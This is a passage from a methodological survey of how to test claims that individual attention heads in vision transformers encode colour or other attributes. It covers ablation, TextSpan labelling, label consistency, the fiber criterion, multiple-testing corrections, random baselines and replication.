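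A head may also matter for colour only because it matters for almost everything. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, studied four video transformers with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials, they ablated a random quarter of the heads, and they then rated each head by the average loss of accuracy when it was ablated. They did this once for recognising actions and once for recognising objects. The top quarters of the two rankings shared 34 to 57 heads, depending on the model, compared with 24 expected by chance. In the V-JEPA model, ablating the top quarter for actions lowered accuracy by 34.3 percentage points on actions and 30.6 on objects.

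We therefore need to compare the damage to a colour task with the damage to tasks that don't require colour. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, made this kind of comparison in the language model Mistral-7B. They selected heads associated with country names and reversed the sign of their outputs. With eight or more heads reversed, the model became noticeably worse at questions whose answer was a country, while its other answers deteriorated more gradually. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method harmed both kinds of answer equally, so those heads were relevant to answering questions but not specific to countries.

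The function may also be spread over many heads. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) found that many components of a ViT often encode the same feature. In two larger models, Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any tested feature, but several together could encode one well. Calling one of these components "the colour head" would be misleading even if it had the highest score for colour.

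To test whether a function is local to one head or distributed across many, one can rank the heads by their colour score, ablate the top one, two, four, eight and so on, and measure each time how well a classifier can still predict colour from the final representation. A steep drop after the first head suggests a local function, and a gradual decline suggests a distributed one. Ranking heads individually can miss those that matter only as a group. In V-JEPA, Yang and colleagues found that ablating a set of heads with short attention distances did more damage than ablating the same number of heads chosen for their individual importance.

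### TextSpan

All these tests start from a guess about which attribute to vary. TextSpan, an algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues developed for CLIP, provides such guesses without editing any images. Each head's contribution to CLIP's image embedding lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so the algorithm can search for texts that describe how the contribution varies from image to image.

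Let $c_k$ be the head's contribution for image $k$ and $r_j$ the embedding of text $j$, projected onto the space that the head's contributions span. TextSpan selects the text along which the contributions vary most, then removes that direction from every contribution and from every text:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \mathrm{Var}_k(r_j\cdot c_k), \qquad c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{c_k\cdot r_{j^*}}{\lVert r_{j^*}\rVert^2}\,r_{j^*}$$

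It repeats this until it has the desired number of texts. For example, suppose a head's contributions for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the candidate texts are "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "red ball" at (0.8, 0.6). The contributions have variances of 9, 1 and 6.12 along these texts, so it picks "red" first. Removing the "red" direction reduces "red ball" to (0, 0.6), with a variance of 0.36. "Round" still has a variance of 1, so it picks "round" second.

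Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan to choose descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L, from a pool of 3,498 written by ChatGPT. For some heads, the chosen descriptions shared a clear theme. The top three for one head were all shapes (a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval), and other heads got descriptions of textures, numbers of objects or places.

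The top five texts for the head labelled "Colors" describe charcoal grey, a sepia-toned photograph, a white backdrop, high-contrast black and white, and red. Four of the five suggest pictures with little or no colour, so the head may distinguish colourful pictures from colourless ones, like head S in the table. If it does, a perturbation test should show that greyscale conversion shifts it strongly and hue rotation hardly at all.

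TextSpan returns a list of text descriptions for every head, whether or not the head has a coherent role, and the list depends on the pool of texts it selects from. After a first round, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, which makes it easier for a head to receive a colour label.

As a check, they replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 texts and everything else in the embedding with averages. Classification accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This small drop is weak evidence for the chosen texts, because a ViT-L head works with vectors of 64 entries. Its contributions span only about 64 dimensions, so any 60 independent directions in that space would preserve most of what the head writes. The stronger evidence is that the ChatGPT texts outperformed both common English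 words and random directions at every list length tested, down to ten.

A causal test also supported the labels. In the Waterbirds experiment described earlier, ablating the heads with place labels improved accuracy more than ablating any of five random sets of ten heads. In the ViT-L, worst-group accuracy was 72.9% after ablating the place heads and 57.7% after ablating the best random set. In a ViT-B/16 the advantage was much smaller, 57.5% against 52.3%.

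### How consistent the labels are

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, measured how often a head's texts share a theme. They took the top five TextSpan texts for each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models. They used ChatGPT to propose one label for each set of five, and three other language models to judge whether each text fitted the label. A head's score was the number of texts, from 0 to 5, that all three models judged to fit. The share of heads with a perfect score ranged from 16.7% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 32.8% in a ViT-L/14 trained on the LAION-2B dataset. In every model, at least two thirds of the heads therefore had one or more texts that the three models didn't all judge to fit.

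A perfect score doesn't guarantee a useful label. Among the ten perfect heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, two have the label "Visual", one "Creative" and one "Stylistic". Almost any description of a picture fits "Visual", so the score favors vague labels. Even a specific label can hide an ambiguity. One "Animals" head has texts about a donkey, a penguin and leopard print patterns, and the last could describe a scarf rather than an animal.

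Madasu and colleagues also tested whether the consistent heads matter. Removing the location heads from a ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy at recognising countries from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This difference supports the "location" label.

The more general finding, that the perfect heads matter more than others, is less certain. On most datasets, removing the perfect heads lowered accuracy more than removing the heads that scored 0 or 1, but there were usually more perfect heads to remove (ten against four in OpenAI's ViT-B/16). In the LAION version of the same architecture, removing 13 perfect heads lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs by 3.9 points, but removing six low-scoring heads lowered it by 7.4.

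Madasu and colleagues also tested equally many random heads and found much less damage than with the perfect heads. But six of the ten perfect heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are in the last layer, which contains only a quarter of the heads they studied. If heads in the last layer matter more in general, part of the difference is due to depth. Basile and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

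### Labels for models without a text encoder

DINO and supervised ViTs have no text encoder, so their heads' outputs can't be compared with texts directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained a linear map $f_i$ for each component $i$, so that the mapped contributions add up to roughly the embedding that CLIP gives the same image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

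The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a direction that the component barely uses, which might give a texture head a colour label.

One check of the labels used DeiT, a supervised ViT whose classifier provides a reference vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It compared the ten classes that best described each component in DeiT's own space with the ten found after mapping to CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the classes matched, compared with 1% expected by chance, so the maps preserve some of what the components represent. Only exact matches count, so "desk" in place of "dining table" is a miss. Even so, a single label obtained this way could easily be wrong.

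Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore recommend scoring every component-feature pair on a continuous scale. They describe a feature such as pattern with several texts, such as "spotted" and "striped", and project both the component's contribution and the whole embedding onto the space these texts span. The score is the correlation between the two projections across images. A head might score 0.6 for colour, 0.5 for texture and 0.1 for location. These scores are much more informative than the name "colour head", and they can be compared with the head's shifts under different edits.

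### Eleven heads with nearly the same caption

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists a full-sentence caption for each of the 48 heads in the last four layers of a CLIP-style ViT-B/16. At least 11 of the captions are about vivid, bright or contrasting colours, and four of those use the phrase "vibrant and contrasting colors". Several others mention strong contrast between light and dark.

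Each caption is plausible on its own, but together they don't distinguish the heads. The heads may be redundant, or the captions may describe what is striking about the images that activate these heads, and many striking photographs are colourful. Perturbations could help decide between these explanations. If the 11 heads respond alike to greyscale conversion, hue rotation, reduced saturation and reduced brightness contrast, redundancy is the better explanation. If their responses differ, the captions are too coarse.

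The list by Madasu and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. If both studies used the same OpenCLIP weights, which seems likely, only two of the 11 heads have perfectly consistent sets of texts. Head 10 in layer 11 is labeled "Colors", and the other is labeled "Descriptions".

A simple way to test a set of captions is to ask people to match each caption to a head's measured responses to a range of edits. For the four heads whose captions have the same wording, people could only guess and would get one right on average.

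### What agreement would add

Labels and perturbations are useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. TextSpan uses unedited photographs, so a colour label may reflect flowers or carnivals, which tend to be colourful, rather than colour itself. Greyscale conversion keeps the flowers and removes the colour, but it also erases some outlines. If a head has a colour label and also shifts when photographs lose their colour, neither flowers alone nor outlines alone are likely to explain both results.

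The strength of this evidence depends on how many heads would pass anyway. Suppose 4 of 48 heads have colour labels, and all four are among the eight heads that respond most to greyscale conversion. If the labels had nothing to do with the responses, the probability would be

$$\binom{8}{4}\Big/\binom{48}{4} = \frac{70}{194{,}580} \approx 0.0004$$

If 30 of the 48 heads had colour labels, finding four of them among the top eight would be no better than chance. Researchers also have to finalise the labels before looking at the shifts, because once they know a head responds to colour, they can easily find a colour-related word in a long list of texts.

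### The fiber criterion

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves that a model's representation can vary even when its predictions don't, although people often infer what a representation contains from the predictions. For example, if a classifier's answers stay the same when the colours change, its representation may still change.

Write the model as $f(x) = c(h(x))$, where $h$ computes the representation and $c$ turns it into a prediction. Now append any extra information $q(x)$ to the representation and let the final step ignore it:

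$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u)$$

The new model gives the same prediction for every image, but its representation may respond to things that the old one didn't. For example, if $h$ gives (3, 4) for a photograph both before and after a colour change, the relative distance is 0. If we append a number that goes from 0 to 1 when the colours change, the representation goes from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 1), a relative distance of 1/5 = 0.2.

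Here, a fiber is the set of all pairs $(h, c)$ that produce the same predictions. Predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when the property is the same for every pair in the fiber. If two pairs produce identical predictions but differ in the property, we cannot tell from any amount of prediction data which pair we have.

Sevetlidis illustrated this with a convolutional classifier trained on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. He appended 128 numbers from a network trained to encode image transformations. Accuracy necessarily stayed at 76.36%, but the average relative distance under colour jitter rose by 0.23. Appending a colour histogram instead raised the distance by 0.15, and appending a histogram of edge directions raised it by less than 0.002.

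These additions were deliberate, so they don't show that training produces unused features. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Sevetlidis trained networks on Waterbirds with different objectives and selected versions that performed similarly, with average accuracies between 87.7% and 89.0%. A linear classifier's accuracy at reading the background from the representation varied more, from 82.1% to 89.3%.

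The criterion has less force for a head in a trained network, because its weights are fixed and one can record its output to see whether it shifts under colour jitter, rather than infer this from the predictions. Sevetlidis makes the same point more generally: measuring activations directly can distinguish models when their predictions cannot. But sensitivity does not establish function. A probe would correctly find that the appended numbers respond to colour, although nothing in the network uses them. A real head could likewise write colour information in a direction that later layers ignore, so a claim about function still needs the causal tests.

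### 3,456 tests

A study that applies 8 edits to all 144 heads of a ViT-B and measures the shift in 3 ways runs 144 × 8 × 3 = 3,456 tests. If no effect existed, about 173 would still pass at the 5% level. The three measures often agree, which makes the actual number vary more but doesn't change the expected number. The ten best results from such a search could all be false positives, even if a paper presents them as findings.

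The null hypothesis also has to be one that could be true. Almost any edit shifts almost every head a little, and a distance can't be negative, so testing whether the average distance exceeds zero would flag nearly all heads. A more useful null hypothesis is that the target edit shifts the head no more than the control edit does.

A permutation test suits this comparison. The researcher first calculates the difference between the two shifts for each content, such as spaniels or mugs. If the edits were equivalent, swapping their shifts within any content would give equally likely data. The researcher therefore swaps the shifts for a random subset of contents, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of all the averages, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

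The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance threshold by the 3,456 tests, which gives about 0.0000145. With $n$ contents there are $2^n$ ways to swap the edits, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^n$. No head can pass with fewer than 17 contents. If swaps are sampled at random instead of all being tried, at least 69,119 samples are also needed.

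The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, by sorting the p-values and finding the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{3{,}456}$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then pass. Sevetlidis used this procedure for 39 tests with 2,000 permutations each, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.0005. That is small enough for 39 tests, but with 3,456 tests, at least 35 would have to reach this minimum for any to pass.

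### Held-out images and random baselines

Picking the head with the highest estimated shift exaggerates its effect, even after correction. If all 144 heads had the same true shift and the estimates differed only through noise, the highest estimate would typically lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Measuring the chosen head again on new images removes this exaggeration. For this reason, Basile and colleagues selected their heads on training questions and tested them on separate ones.

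The ten random sets of heads are enough to show whether random heads usually have an effect, but a selected set that is no better than random would have about a 9% chance of beating all ten. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 19 random sets.

Another baseline is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity because they hadn't corrected for multiple tests. The paper runs a similar test on such a language model. Using 300 film reviews, it finds directions in the activations that correlate "significantly" with whether a review is positive, and a simple classifier predicts the sentiment better than chance.

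Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss because random weights can preserve real differences between the inputs. They can also preserve differences between images, so running every test on an untrained copy of the ViT shows how much of the shift requires no learning.

The paper also suggests randomising only one block. In a ViT, one could keep the earlier layers trained and randomise a single head. If the randomised head shifts as much as the trained one, the shift probably comes from the head's input. Random weights may spread attention differently, so several random versions are worth trying.

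### Replication in other networks

Training the same architecture again from different random weights gives a network with its own set of heads, and head 5 in layer 6 of one need not correspond to head 5 in layer 6 of the other. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore searched for the best match. For each head in one language model, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of every other copy, and averaged the similarities:

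$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\ \overline{\cos}\big(A_h,\, A^{(n)}_{h'}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, and the bar denotes an average over 100 texts. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, so heads in the middle layers are the least likely to reappear in the same form.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous word. These heads emerged at about the same point in training in every copy of the model, but in different places in the network. A replication should therefore look for a head with the same function, even if its number is different.

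Both studies examined language models, and ViT heads may differ in stability. The same approach would work with perturbations, by matching heads on their responses to a set of edits. The best of 12 candidates will be somewhat similar by chance, so the match needs to be confirmed on new images and compared with the best match in an untrained network.

Finding similar heads in models with different training, as Tartaglini and Lepori did for contours, is stronger evidence that the response is not an accident of one training run, but it doesn't remove confounds the models share. If they all learned from photographs in which grass is green, they may all have a head that responds to both grass and green.

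### Null results

A head that shows no significant shift may still respond to the attribute, so the confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. Suppose the shift exceeds the control shift by 0.01, measured as a fraction of the distance between unrelated images. An interval from −0.01 to 0.03 rules out any sizeable average response to that edit in those images, whereas an interval from −0.3 to 0.32 rules out very little.

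Correcting for many tests makes uninformative null results more common. A single uncorrected test needs about 200 independent contents to detect an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five. At the Bonferroni threshold for 3,456 tests, each test needs about 670.

The result also applies only to the edit and measure used. Head S would show no shift under hue rotation, and CKA would miss a constant shift, however large. Gandelsman and colleagues give similar reasons why TextSpan finds no clear theme for some heads. A head may have no coherent role, the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a role only in combination.

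A null result from ablation is even weaker evidence because of the redundancy described earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own ablations, which remove one head at a time. If ablating a head has no effect on a colour task, the otherwise intact network can do that task without it, but the head may still carry colour information.

Researchers can also test whether the method could have found an effect by adding a small colour-dependent vector to a head's output, rerunning the whole analysis and seeing whether it detects the head. If the analysis misses an added shift of 0.2 but finds one of 0.4, its null results are only weak evidence against real shifts below 0.4.
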